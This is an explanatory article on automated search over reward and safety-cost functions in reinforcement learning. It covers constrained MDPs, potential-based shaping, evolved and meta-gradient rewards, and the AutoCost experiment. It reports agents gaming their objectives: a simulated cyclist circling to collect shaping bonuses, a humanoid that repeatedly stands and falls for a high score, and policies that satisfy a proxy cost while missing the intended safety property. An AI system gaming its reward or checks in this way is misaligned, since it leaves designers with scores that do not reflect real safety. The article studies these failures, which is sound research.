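# Automated search over reward and cost functions in reinforcement learning, and the risk of optimising a proxy for safety

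## Rewards, costs and the search for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that produce a high total numerical reward. People have applied it to robots, self-driving cars, board games and recommender systems. A designer must write the rule that assigns the reward and, where the agent could do damage, usually a second rule that assigns a cost to unsafe events. Both rules are hard to get right. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards are suboptimal.

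Researchers have therefore begun to automate the job. A search program proposes many candidate rewards or costs, trains an agent under each one, scores the trained agents and keeps the candidates whose agents score best. The score is the weak point because people design it too, and an effective search will raise it whether or not the agent becomes safer. How strongly a perfect safety score indicates that an agent is safe after such a search depends on what the score measures and how the search used it.

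### The constrained problem

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Take a delivery robot that carries parcels through a warehouse where people work. Its state is its position, its speed and the readings of its distance sensors; its actions are motor commands; its reward might be 1 for each parcel delivered. A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. The learner is the algorithm that produces a policy from experience, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

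$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The expectation averages over all the random outcomes along the way. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5% as much as an immediate one.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c$ and a limit $d$. The expected discounted cost $J_c(\pi)$ is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$, and the problem becomes

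$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced the widely used learner CPO, formulated the problem this way, allowing several costs and limits. The formula has hardly changed since. *CSPO* (2026) uses it, adding only the condition that costs are never negative.

A policy can satisfy a limit on expected total cost and still go far over that limit in some runs. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in a forbidden area, the limit is 0.5, and there is no discounting. A policy that stays out of the area in nineteen runs out of twenty and spends ten steps there in the other has an expected cost of exactly 0.5, so it satisfies the limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists an alternative that addresses this problem, which is to require that the total cost stay under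 a bound with at least a chosen probability. A limit of zero removes the problem if costs cannot be negative, because every run with a nonzero probability must then have a total cost of zero. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023), which evolved a safety cost by automated search, aimed for that limit.

### Why an indicator cost is hard to learn from

The simplest cost is an indicator that equals 1 when the agent is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. It is easy to write and check, but it gives the learner very little information. A robot one centimetre outside the forbidden area receives the same 0 as a robot ten metres away. The learner can estimate the future cost from a given state only from runs in which a violation happened, and those runs become rare as the policy improves. Most batches of experience then contain no cost, but they all still contain reward, and the reward for quick deliveries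 favours the short path along the edge of the forbidden area.

He et al. found that two standard learners, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, kept violating the constraint after training had converged, even with the limit at zero. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight that grows while the agent is over the limit.

Another difficulty is that when a cost arrives only once in an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), the learner has to work out which of several hundred steps caused it. The method in *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) assigns each step a share of the episode's cost. In navigation and grid tasks, agents trained with this method had violation rates up to four times lower than agents trained on the true cost function, at comparable reward. Although the true cost is accurate by definition, it was a poor training signal.

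A cost given once at the end of a run can be spread over the run's steps without changing the problem. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), an expert marks each recorded run 1 if it contains an unsafe step and 0 if not. A model learns to predict the mark, and the cost of a step is the change in the prediction at that step. The learner gets a signal at every step instead of one at the end. If the step costs of every run add up to its original mark, every policy has the same expected total cost as before, so the same policies satisfy the cost limit. Many per-step costs lack this property, and a search over costs does not test for it.

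### Reward and fitness

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes two quantities that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. The reward is what the agent maximises while it learns. The fitness is the score the designer uses to judge the agent's whole history (in biology, the score would be reproductive success). The two need not be equal, and often they should not be.

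Their main demonstration is a six-by-six grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which the agent is not hungry adds one to its fitness, while drinking adds nothing. But a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step, so an agent that stays beside the food soon goes hungry. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They measured the fitness that a simple learner accumulated under each function over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

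The obvious choice, a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise, did very badly. The best reward function gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty, 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty. The difference of 0.04 between the last two values, which penalises thirst, mattered a great deal. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had some thirst penalty, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, the agent kept its thirst quenched but did not eat often enough.

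A reward can therefore serve the designer better than the designer's own score, because it gives the agent credit for useful steps along the way. In the same experiment, some agents did well on a measurable proxy, water, but failed on fitness. This was harmless in a grid world, where the experimenters had defined fitness as exactly what they wanted and could see the failure in the score.

### The two loops

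A follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes the search for a reward as a formula. Let $A$ be the learner, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of candidate reward functions, $P$ a distribution over environments $E$, and $F$ the fitness function. The optimal reward function is

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

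The search has two nested loops. The inner loop draws an environment, trains the learner in it under a candidate reward $r$, and records the history $h$ of what happened. The outer loop computes the fitness score $F(h)$, averages it over environments, and uses the average to choose the next candidate. Ma and colleagues, whose system has a language model write the candidate rewards as code, call this the reward design problem and state it more briefly as finding the reward $R$ that maximises $F(A_M(R))$, where $A_M(R)$ is the policy that the learner produces in the environment $M$ under $R$. They add that the designer can access $F$ only by testing policies. The outer loop therefore gets a score for each policy it submits, but has no formula for $F$ to inspect or differentiate.

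*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems built around language models, describes the same cycle of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating its behaviour and revising the reward. It also identifies the trade-off that motivates this cycle. A reward that is easy to learn from may not match the designer's intent, and one that does match it, such as a signal given only when the task is complete, may be too sparse to learn from.

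Under this formula, evaluating each candidate requires at least one full training run. This is why the early experiments used tiny grids, and why searches could not be applied to complicated robots until simulation required less compute. The learner $A$ is also part of the formula, so a reward is optimal for a particular learner, and a cost function that corrects one algorithm's undesirable behaviour may not help another.

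For a safety cost the same two loops look like this. Write $c$ for the cost function that the test environment supplies and $c_\theta$ for a candidate cost with adjustable parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\; J_c(\pi_\theta),\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ J_{c+c_\theta}(\pi)\le d.$$

The inner loop trains a policy under the sum of the two costs. The outer loop scores that policy on $c$ alone and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the score. This is the form that He and colleagues use.

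### What the robot should do, what it pays for, what it trains on

The warehouse robot must not hurt people. This is the intended safety property, meaning what the designer wants to be true of the robot at work, whether or not any number measures it. The simulator cannot measure this property.

The simulator's builders drew circles on the floor around the places where people usually stand, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside one. This is the benchmark cost, $c$ in the formula above, and "zero violation" means that the evaluated episodes recorded none of it. This cost is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one the designer wants. The robot can run into somebody who has stepped out of a circle without incurring any benchmark cost, and it can incur that cost by crossing an empty circle at night, even though it harms nobody.

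The outer loop finds the searched cost, $c_\theta$, so nobody writes it by hand. It might be a small neural network that maps distance-sensor readings to a number between 0 and 1, high near the edge of a circle and low in the open. It may be positive on steps where the benchmark cost is zero. He et al. call the benchmark cost "extrinsic" and the searched cost "intrinsic".

The search formula contains the benchmark cost twice and the searched cost once. It does not contain the intended safety property.

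It is hard to write the intended property directly as a reward, partly because nobody knows how to compute "hurt" from sensor readings. There is also a theoretical obstacle. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) gives the exact conditions under which a designer's preferences amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the latest step. The preferences must satisfy five axioms, including continuity. Continuity implies that if the designer prefers a fast delivery to a slow one and a slow one to an injury, then some gamble between the fast delivery and the injury must be exactly as good as the slow delivery. A designer who would refuse any such gamble, however small the chance of injury, violates the axiom, and no reward of this kind can represent that designer's preferences. A separate cost with a limit of zero comes much closer, which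 is one good argument for the CMDP, but it does so only for the events that the cost function covers.

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of "safe". Gu and colleagues collect several from the literature: an agent is safe if it never reaches a state that people have labelled unsafe, if it acts as humans wish, or if it can always return to any state it has visited. The circles on the warehouse floor fit the first definition, which is the easiest of these to turn into a benchmark.

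### Shaping that leaves the problem alone

Before anyone searched for costs automatically, engineers shaped rewards by hand, training the learner on $r+F$, where $F$ here denotes a bonus for apparent progress, not fitness. Such bonuses can backfire. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per move and receives 100 at the goal. If it also receives a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. The bicycle then gains 1 on every round trip, so without discounting it earns more by repeating the trip forever than by reaching the goal. This happened in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal without penalising it for driving away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

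The cure is to charge for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and let the bonus for a move from $s$ to $s'$ be $F=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Over an episode of $T$ steps the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$$

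$$=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes, leaving only its first and last terms. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) notes that the last term vanishes when the episode runs forever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same constant and the ranking of policies stays the same. In episodes that end, the designer can get the same effect by setting $\Phi$ to zero in the final state. In the bicycle example, the potential-based bonus subtracts 3 for each move in the wrong direction, so a round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

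Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form will make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. Jenner and colleagues showed that knowing that some moves are impossible does not generally make other forms safe, provided that the agent's actions can still determine where it goes next.

Shaping leaves the solution to the problem unchanged, so its only benefit is that it makes that solution easier to learn. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for learners that keep a running estimate of the value of each action, shaping with $\Phi$ produces the same updates as starting the estimates from values set by $\Phi$.

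The algebra does not care whether the number it sums is a reward or a cost. Replace $c$ by $c'=c+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ and, under the same conditions,

$$J_{c'}(\pi)=J_c(\pi)-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

*Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses the idea with a potential that rises as a violation gets closer, so approaching danger adds cost and backing away reduces it. This shaping also subtracts a constant, the expected starting potential, from every policy's expected discounted cost. The shift matters when the cost is compared with a fixed limit, whereas adding a constant to every policy's reward leaves their ranking unchanged. If the robot starts at a potential of 2 and the designer leaves the limit at zero, the shaped constraint admits policies with a true discounted cost of up to 2. The designer has to change the limit from $d$ to $d-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$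 or make the potential zero at the start.

Refunds also make some costs negative, so keeping the total at or below zero no longer guarantees that every step was free of cost. He et al. tried a hand-made cost equal to the robot's previous distance from the nearest hazard minus its current distance. Neither of their learners reached zero violations with it, which they attributed to the negative values. This cost is purely a potential term, with no underlying cost to shape. Without discounting, its sum over an episode telescopes to the first distance minus the last, so a robot can drive straight through a hazard, finish farther away than it began, and still have a negative total cost.

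Even with the limit set correctly, the guarantee covers only the best policy, which a learner may not find. In experiments with *RECREG* (2026), a method for safe reinforcement learning, potential-based shaping made training somewhat less stable, and the learner settled on a suboptimal policy. With a different learner, training collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

Searched costs mostly fall outside this theory. A cost that depends only on the current state cannot be a potential term unless it is the same everywhere, because $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ would have to be equal for every next state $s'$, which forces $\Phi$ to be constant. A search over such costs therefore changes the constraint itself. If the searched cost is never negative and the limit stays the same, any policy that satisfies $J_{c+c_\theta}\le d$ also satisfies $J_c\le d$, so the set of acceptable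 policies can shrink but not grow. Adding the searched cost therefore cannot loosen the constraint on the circles. However, a policy that avoids every circle and hits people in the aisles between them stays acceptable unless the searched cost happens to penalise the aisles, and the fitness score does not reward a cost for doing so.

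## Evolving and learning reward functions

Before language models could write reward code, researchers searched for rewards with brute force, simulated evolution and gradient-based optimisation. These methods all use the two loops, but they differ in how the outer loop finds the next candidate and how much information about the learner it can get during the search.

### Trying every candidate

The simplest outer loop tests every candidate reward. In the food-and-water experiment, Singh and colleagues took their 3,240 rewards from a coarse grid of values between −1 and 1. For each reward, they tried several learning rates and exploration rates, and averaged the fitness under each setting over many worlds with food and water in random corners. They scored each reward by its best average and selected the one with the highest score.

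In their second experiment, the grid holds two boxes with food inside. When the agent opens a box, the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the very next step, and an open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent does in that half can raise its fitness. Singh and colleagues searched about 54,000 reward functions. Under the best one, a hungry agent normally lost 0.05 per step but only 0.01 while one box was half open, which made opening boxes worthwhile even when they were empty. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes during the first half of their lives and ate at a nearly constant rate from the moment food appeared. Under the best reward based on eating alone, agents had to start learning about the boxes only once food appeared.

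For the first 10,000 steps, agents with the best and worst reward functions both had zero fitness. The outer loop could distinguish them only because it scored each agent over its whole lifetime.

An agent can do better at the designer's goal when it pursues something else, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, traced this advantage to the agent's limitations. They built an agent that plans a fixed number of moves ahead and put it in a grid of three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. Once the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, up to eight moves of planning away. An agent that plans only three moves ahead often sees no reward, so it moves at random. The searched reward had one term for eating and another for taking an action the agent had not taken recently in the same place. The second term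 sent the agent through the corridors systematically. At intermediate planning depths this helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra moves of planning. At a depth of eight or more it did not help, because the agent could already plan its way to any worm.

In a harder version, the agent could see the worm only when standing on it. With the designer's reward, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.006 eaten by an agent acting at random. With the best reward found by the search, which gave the novelty term nearly seven times the weight of eating, it ate 0.0745. An agent that kept track of where it had already looked ate 0.1153.

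A searched reward of this kind corrects for the weaknesses of a particular learner. Sorg and colleagues optimised the reward separately for each planning depth, and conjectured that there is less to correct as agents become less limited.

### Evolving reward programs

Brute-force search becomes impractical once a reward has more than a handful of parameters. Ten parameters with twenty possible values each give about ten trillion candidates. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead used genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs. Each candidate was a program that read some of the state variables and returned a reward. The outer loop trained agents under each program in a sample of food-and-water worlds and scored the program by the agents' fitness. It then created the next generation by randomly varying programs that had scored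 well. Niekum used PushGP, a system that can in principle express any computable function.

Evolution found a better reward than the brute-force search did with the same two inputs, hunger and thirst, because it could use values between the grid points. When Niekum added the agent's coordinates as inputs, the search lagged for about ten generations and then found a slightly better reward still. He also added up to four useless inputs, random integers from 0 to 4, which slowed progress relatively little.

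Niekum contrasted his rewards with potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. An evolved reward defines a new problem, which should be easier than the original and have a closely related solution. The method does not guarantee that the solutions will be closely related, and the fitness score is the only check on whether they are.

A longer study by Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, found small but statistically significant gains in worlds that stayed the same. The gains were larger when the world changed during the agent's life and when lives were short. This fits the explanation based on agents' limitations, since an agent with little time to learn benefits most from a reward that already encodes part of the solution.

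### Robots that inherit their rewards

Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, had evolved rewards on physical robots two years earlier. The robots, called Cyber Rodents, were 22 centimetres long and had two wheels, a camera and distance sensors. Three of them shared a 6-by-5-metre arena with battery packs and four obstacles. The experimenters fixed the "extrinsic" rewards for avoiding collisions, capturing batteries and "mating", in which two robots exchanged software by infrared. Evolution produced an "intrinsic" reward for seeing a battery pack or another robot.

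The learner maximised the average intrinsic reward, with the extrinsic rewards as constraints. All three robots learned to forage after about 130 minutes. Without the constraints, a robot only wandered around the arena, which was not useful but may have earned it a lot of intrinsic reward.

This is the reverse of searching for a safety cost, because the designer's requirements are the constraints and evolution changes the objective. Even a strange evolved reward cannot make the robot violate the collision constraint, provided that the learner actually satisfies its constraints.

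In embodied evolution, selection happens within the population as robots meet and pass on "genes". *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence* (Doya and Taniguchi, 2019) describes this process in simulated colonies of Cyber Rodents over 40 generations. A robot's genes set its reward function, its learning parameters and the network that switched it between foraging and mating. The probability of selection for the next generation was proportional to the parent's battery level, and each copy received small random changes. Some colonies split into two types. Foragers mated only when fully charged, while trackers sought mates often, even on a low battery. The two types had distinct genes and coexisted stably. The same selection rule favoured two different behaviours, neither of which could have been predicted from the rule.

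Evolution on hardware is slow because robots are few. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, addressed this by having a small population of virtual agents take turns in each robot. More recent work stays in simulation and does without an explicit fitness score. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents inherit a reward function from a parent, learn under it, pass mutated versions to their offspring, and die of hunger or old age, so reward functions that lead to starvation die out with the agents that carry them.

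### A thousand training runs

By 2019 simulation took little enough computing to make searching over rewards practical for complicated bodies. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) tested a system called AutoRL on four tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator: making a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker and a humanoid travel, and making a humanoid stand up. Engineers had already written a reward for each task as a weighted sum of terms, such as speed or height, penalties for effort and hard impacts, and a bonus for staying alive, and AutoRL varied only the weights.

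The search began with 100 random weightings and trained an agent under each, in parallel. It scored each agent over 50 episodes, by distance travelled or height reached. Whenever a run finished, the program fitted a statistical model to all the scores so far and used it to choose the next weighting. The choice balanced weightings with high predicted scores against those whose scores were still uncertain. This technique is called Gaussian process bandits and, despite the paper's title, it does not breed new candidates from earlier ones. After up to 1,000 runs, the program kept the policy with the best score. With the learner PPO, one humanoid run took about 158 million simulated steps, so a full search could take 158 billion.

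With SAC as the learner, AutoRL did better on all four tasks than leaving the reward unchanged and tuning only the learner's own settings, such as its learning rate. On the walking humanoid, it did better by 489%. With PPO, it did better only on the walker and the walking humanoid. The weights it found also depended on the learner. For humanoid distance, the search with SAC gave weights of 0.91 for speed and 0.34 for impacts, while the search with PPO gave 0.19 and 0.84. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since quite different weightings can score about the same, but it doesn't support the idea that the search had found the right reward for walking.

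In the standing task, Faust and colleagues scored agents on the height they reached rather than on whether they stood up to about 1.4 metres. Few agents stood up that far, and a pass-or-fail score would have treated sitting up or rising to one knee as the same failure as lying still. The best agent rose steadily to just above kneeling and stayed there. In another set of experiments, they scored agents on the task's standard total reward, and the search produced a humanoid that stood up fully, fell over, and started again in a loop. Its score was excellent, and only someone watching the video could see that this was probably not what anyone had meant by standing up.

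### Differentiating through the learner

In all of these searches, the score does not show which way to change the reward. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) introduces LIRPG, an algorithm that computes this direction for learners that improve a policy by gradient steps.

Let the policy $\pi_w$ be a neural network with weights $w$, and let the searched reward $r_\theta$ be another network with parameters $\theta$. After an episode, the learner adds up what the agent received from step $t$ onwards, counting both the designer's reward $r$ and the searched reward, with a factor $\rho$ to scale the second:

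$$G_t=\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{i-t}\big[r(s_i,a_i)+\rho\, r_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big].$$

It then changes the weights so that actions with a high total become more likely:

$$w'=w+\alpha\,G_t\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the gradient is the direction of weight change that makes action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$.

How would the new weights $w'$ have come out under a slightly different searched reward? The old weights and the designer's rewards are already fixed at this point, so $\theta$ enters only through $r_\theta$:

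$$\nabla_\theta w'=\alpha\rho\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{i-t}\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_i,a_i)\Big]\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The new weights in turn determine the true return $J_r(\pi_{w'})$, which counts only the designer's reward. The chain rule joins the two steps:

$$\nabla_\theta J_r(\pi_{w'})=\alpha\rho\,\big[\nabla_{w'}J_r(\pi_{w'})\cdot\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a_t\mid s_t)\big]\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{i-t}\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_i,a_i).$$

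This is the meta-gradient. The dot product in square brackets is positive if making $a_t$ more likely would raise the true return. The update to $\theta$ then increases the searched reward on step $t$ and the steps after it. If the dot product is negative, the update decreases those rewards. Suppose the warehouse robot turned left at a crossing and more left turns there would mean faster deliveries. The search then raises the reward for the turn and for what followed it, and the next policy update favours the turn more strongly.

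Strictly, measuring $\nabla_{w'}J_r$ needs a fresh episode under the new policy. Zheng and colleagues reused the old episode and corrected for the mismatch by dividing by the probability that the old policy had given each action. The policy and reward therefore improve together, episode by episode, and one training run replaces the hundreds that AutoRL needed. However, the meta-gradient accounts only for the reward's effect on the next update, not on later ones.

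LIRPG beat its baseline, the same learner without a searched reward, on all 15 Atari games that Zheng and colleagues tried, and by more than 10% on nine. These results somewhat overstate its advantage, because for each game they tried six values of $\rho$ and four of another setting and plotted the best result, while the baseline ran on its default settings. They also tested LIRPG on five MuJoCo tasks in which the designer's reward arrived only every 20 steps, this time without tuning settings for each task. LIRPG did better than the baseline on four tasks and worse on the ant. They then trained policies on the searched reward alone, so that the designer's reward influenced the policy only through $\theta$. This worked about as well as using both rewards in three of the five tasks, and better in one.

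### Correcting a misleading reward

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, asked what to do with a designer's hints when some of the hints may be bad. Their method, BARFI, starts from a primary reward $r$, which states the goal, and a hand-written auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$, which is supposed to help. It learns how to combine them:

$$r_\theta(s,a)=\theta_1(s,a)+\theta_2(s)\,r(s,a)+\theta_3(s)\,r_{\text{aux}}(s,a).$$

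The search is a bilevel optimisation, meaning an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\gamma'}\;J_r(\pi_{w^*})-\kappa\gamma'\qquad\text{where}\qquad w^*=A(r_\theta,\gamma').$$

The learner $A$ trains to convergence under the combined reward and a discount factor $\gamma'$ that the search selects, and the outer level scores the finished policy on the primary reward alone. The term $\kappa\gamma'$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant, penalises long horizons and so favours rewards that immediately indicate whether an action was good. Without this penalty, the search could discard every hint, good or bad, without lowering the outer score.

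LIRPG differentiates a single update, whereas BARFI needs the derivative of the end point of training. It gets this without retracing the path. Write $\Delta(w,\theta)$ for the learner's expected update. When training has converged, $\Delta(w^*,\theta)=0$, and this must still hold after a small change in $\theta$ has shifted $w^*$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial w}\,\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}=-\Big(\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial w}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}.$$

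A learner with one weight and the update $\Delta=\theta-2w$ stops at $w^*=\theta/2$, and the formula correctly gives $dw^*/d\theta=1/2$. For a large network the inverse takes a lot of compute, so BARFI approximates it with a series whose compute grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Gupta and colleagues also built a version that stores every inner update and differentiates through all of them. It learned too, but its memory and compute grew with the number of updates, and they advise against it.

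One test of BARFI used CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and a perfect score is 500. When the auxiliary reward favoured the actions of a known bad policy, simply adding it to the primary reward gave a score of 9.04, while BARFI scored 475.5. When the auxiliary reward was good, addition scored 498.9 and BARFI 487.2, so the protection lowers the score only slightly. Another test used a grid world that gave 100 for reaching the goal and a misguided 50 for each entry into the centre square, so an agent could do well by entering the centre repeatedly. BARFI learned a weight that turned this bonus into a penalty.

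BARFI depends on the primary reward $r$ being correct. It can detect a bad hint because policies that follow the hint score poorly on $r$, but if $r$ itself is wrong, the outer level has nothing to compare it with. A search for a safety cost depends on the benchmark cost in the same way.

### A learned price for violations

Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, applied meta-gradients to a constrained problem. Learners such as PPO-Lagrangian maximise $J_r-\lambda J_c$, where the weight $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier, acts as the price of one unit of cost. In MetaL, the method that Calian and colleagues built, the price changes by this rule:

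$$\lambda'=\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha e^{m}(J_c-d)\big).$$

$m$ sets how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. MetaL learns $m$ as LIRPG learns $\theta$, using the chain rule to compute how $m$ affects an outer objective through the multiplier and then the learner's update.

That outer score is the critic's prediction error on a held-out batch of experience, not the reward or the cost. The critic is the part of the learner that estimates future reward minus weighted cost. Calian and colleagues tried other scores, and this one worked best, probably because their learner needs an accurate critic to find a good policy.

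The experiments trained four simulated bodies under constraints that ranged from easy to impossible to satisfy. When the constraint could be satisfied, as in one test on a cart and pole, early violations pushed $m$ up, the penalty weight adjusted quickly, and both settled once the cost reached the limit. When it could not, the cost stayed above the limit and $m$ fell. The learning rate of the penalty weight depends exponentially on $m$, so it soon dropped to almost nothing and the weight froze. The agent then maximised reward minus a fixed penalty per violation, and kept violating the constraint. The comparison learner, RC-D4PG, does not adapt its learning rate and kept optimising to satisfy the constraint. It committed fewer violations, but its reward collapsed.

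The averages below cover all the bodies and settings. Overshoot is the average cost above the limit, and the last column is the return minus 1,000 times the overshoot.

| Learner | Return | Overshoot | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, no constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| RC-D4PG, fixed learning rate | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| Fixed price of 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |

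MetaL has the best penalised return, although it exceeds the limit by more than RC-D4PG does. Whether that counts as a success depends on the factor of 1,000, which Calian and colleagues chose so that reward and constraint would weigh about equally. They say the method is for violations that are undesirable but not catastrophic, such as using too much energy, and for those it seems a sensible compromise. If a warehouse robot were trained the same way in an aisle too narrow to avoid people, the training would settle on a penalty for entering the circles and the robot would keep delivering parcels, even though an operator might much prefer it to stop.

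### Evolution and gradients compared

The training runs of an evolutionary search are independent enough to run in parallel. AutoRL's 1,000 runs on 100 machines took about ten times as long as one run, though they still used the compute of all 1,000. LIRPG and MetaL search within a single training run. BARFI lies in between, because its inner loop has to approach convergence but each round can start from the previous round's policy.

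Gradient methods can handle far more parameters than evolutionary search. LIRPG's reward for Atari was a neural network that took the screen image as input, while AutoRL adjusted at most four weights. But a gradient method needs a reward that varies smoothly with its parameters, so unlike genetic programming, it cannot test a new "if" statement or a different program structure. It also needs access to the learner's internal workings, whereas an evolutionary search can use any learner that will train a policy.

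For safety, the biggest difference between these methods is the signal they need. Evolution needs one number per trained agent, and the number can come from any source, such as a count of collisions or a score from a person who watched the video. LIRPG and BARFI need the designer's objective as a reward that they can record during the episode, which excludes much of what a person would notice. MetaL's outer score is even further from what a safety engineer would want to know.

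Both kinds of search lose their signal when there are no violations. If every candidate in a population has a perfect record, evolution has no basis for selecting one over another. If a batch of experience contains no cost, the estimated gradient of the cost is also zero. The search therefore can't distinguish between two cost functions that both keep the robot out of the circles, even if the robot passes people at walking pace under one and at full speed under the other.

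Most of these methods are now mainly of historical interest. Since 2023, systems such as Eureka have used a language model to write candidate rewards as code, which keeps the open-ended form of genetic programming but replaces random variation with informed guesses. Gradient methods remain a separate line of research. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) proposes a meta-learning method in which an agent designs its own reward signals during training, without an expert.

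## Evolving a safety cost: the AutoCost experiment

Researchers had searched over reward functions for more than a decade before anyone searched over safety costs. In AutoCost, He and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the first automated search for a cost function that would bring violations to zero. They worked in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that OpenAI released in 2019 and that many researchers use to test safe learners.

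In the task used for the search, a small robot drives across a flat floor to a green goal area. It earns reward for getting closer and a bonus of 1 for arriving, after which the goal moves to a random new place. The floor also has circular hazards, which the robot can drive through, but it incurs benchmark cost while it is inside one. For a hazard of radius $R$, the cost at each step is $\max(0, R-\text{distance to the centre})$. Like an indicator, this cost is zero everywhere outside the hazard, but inside it increases towards the centre.

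### A limit of zero that learners miss

When He and colleagues set the cost limit to 0.5 per episode, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both brought the average cost down to 0.5, but both kept violating the constraint when the limit was zero. He and colleagues noticed that the learners oscillate around the limit instead of settling below it. Episodes above and below a limit of 0.5 can cancel out, but no episode has a negative cost to offset a violation when the limit is zero.

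CPO has a mathematical guarantee, but it is too loose to help here. At each update CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that stay close to the current policy and keep the estimated cost within the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that the true cost of the new policy is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest change of policy allowed in one update. The quantity $\epsilon$ is the most that following the new policy for a single step, from any state, would change the expected future cost under the old one. With the settings that He and colleagues used, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. A limit of zero therefore guarantees almost nothing unless $\epsilon$ is tiny.

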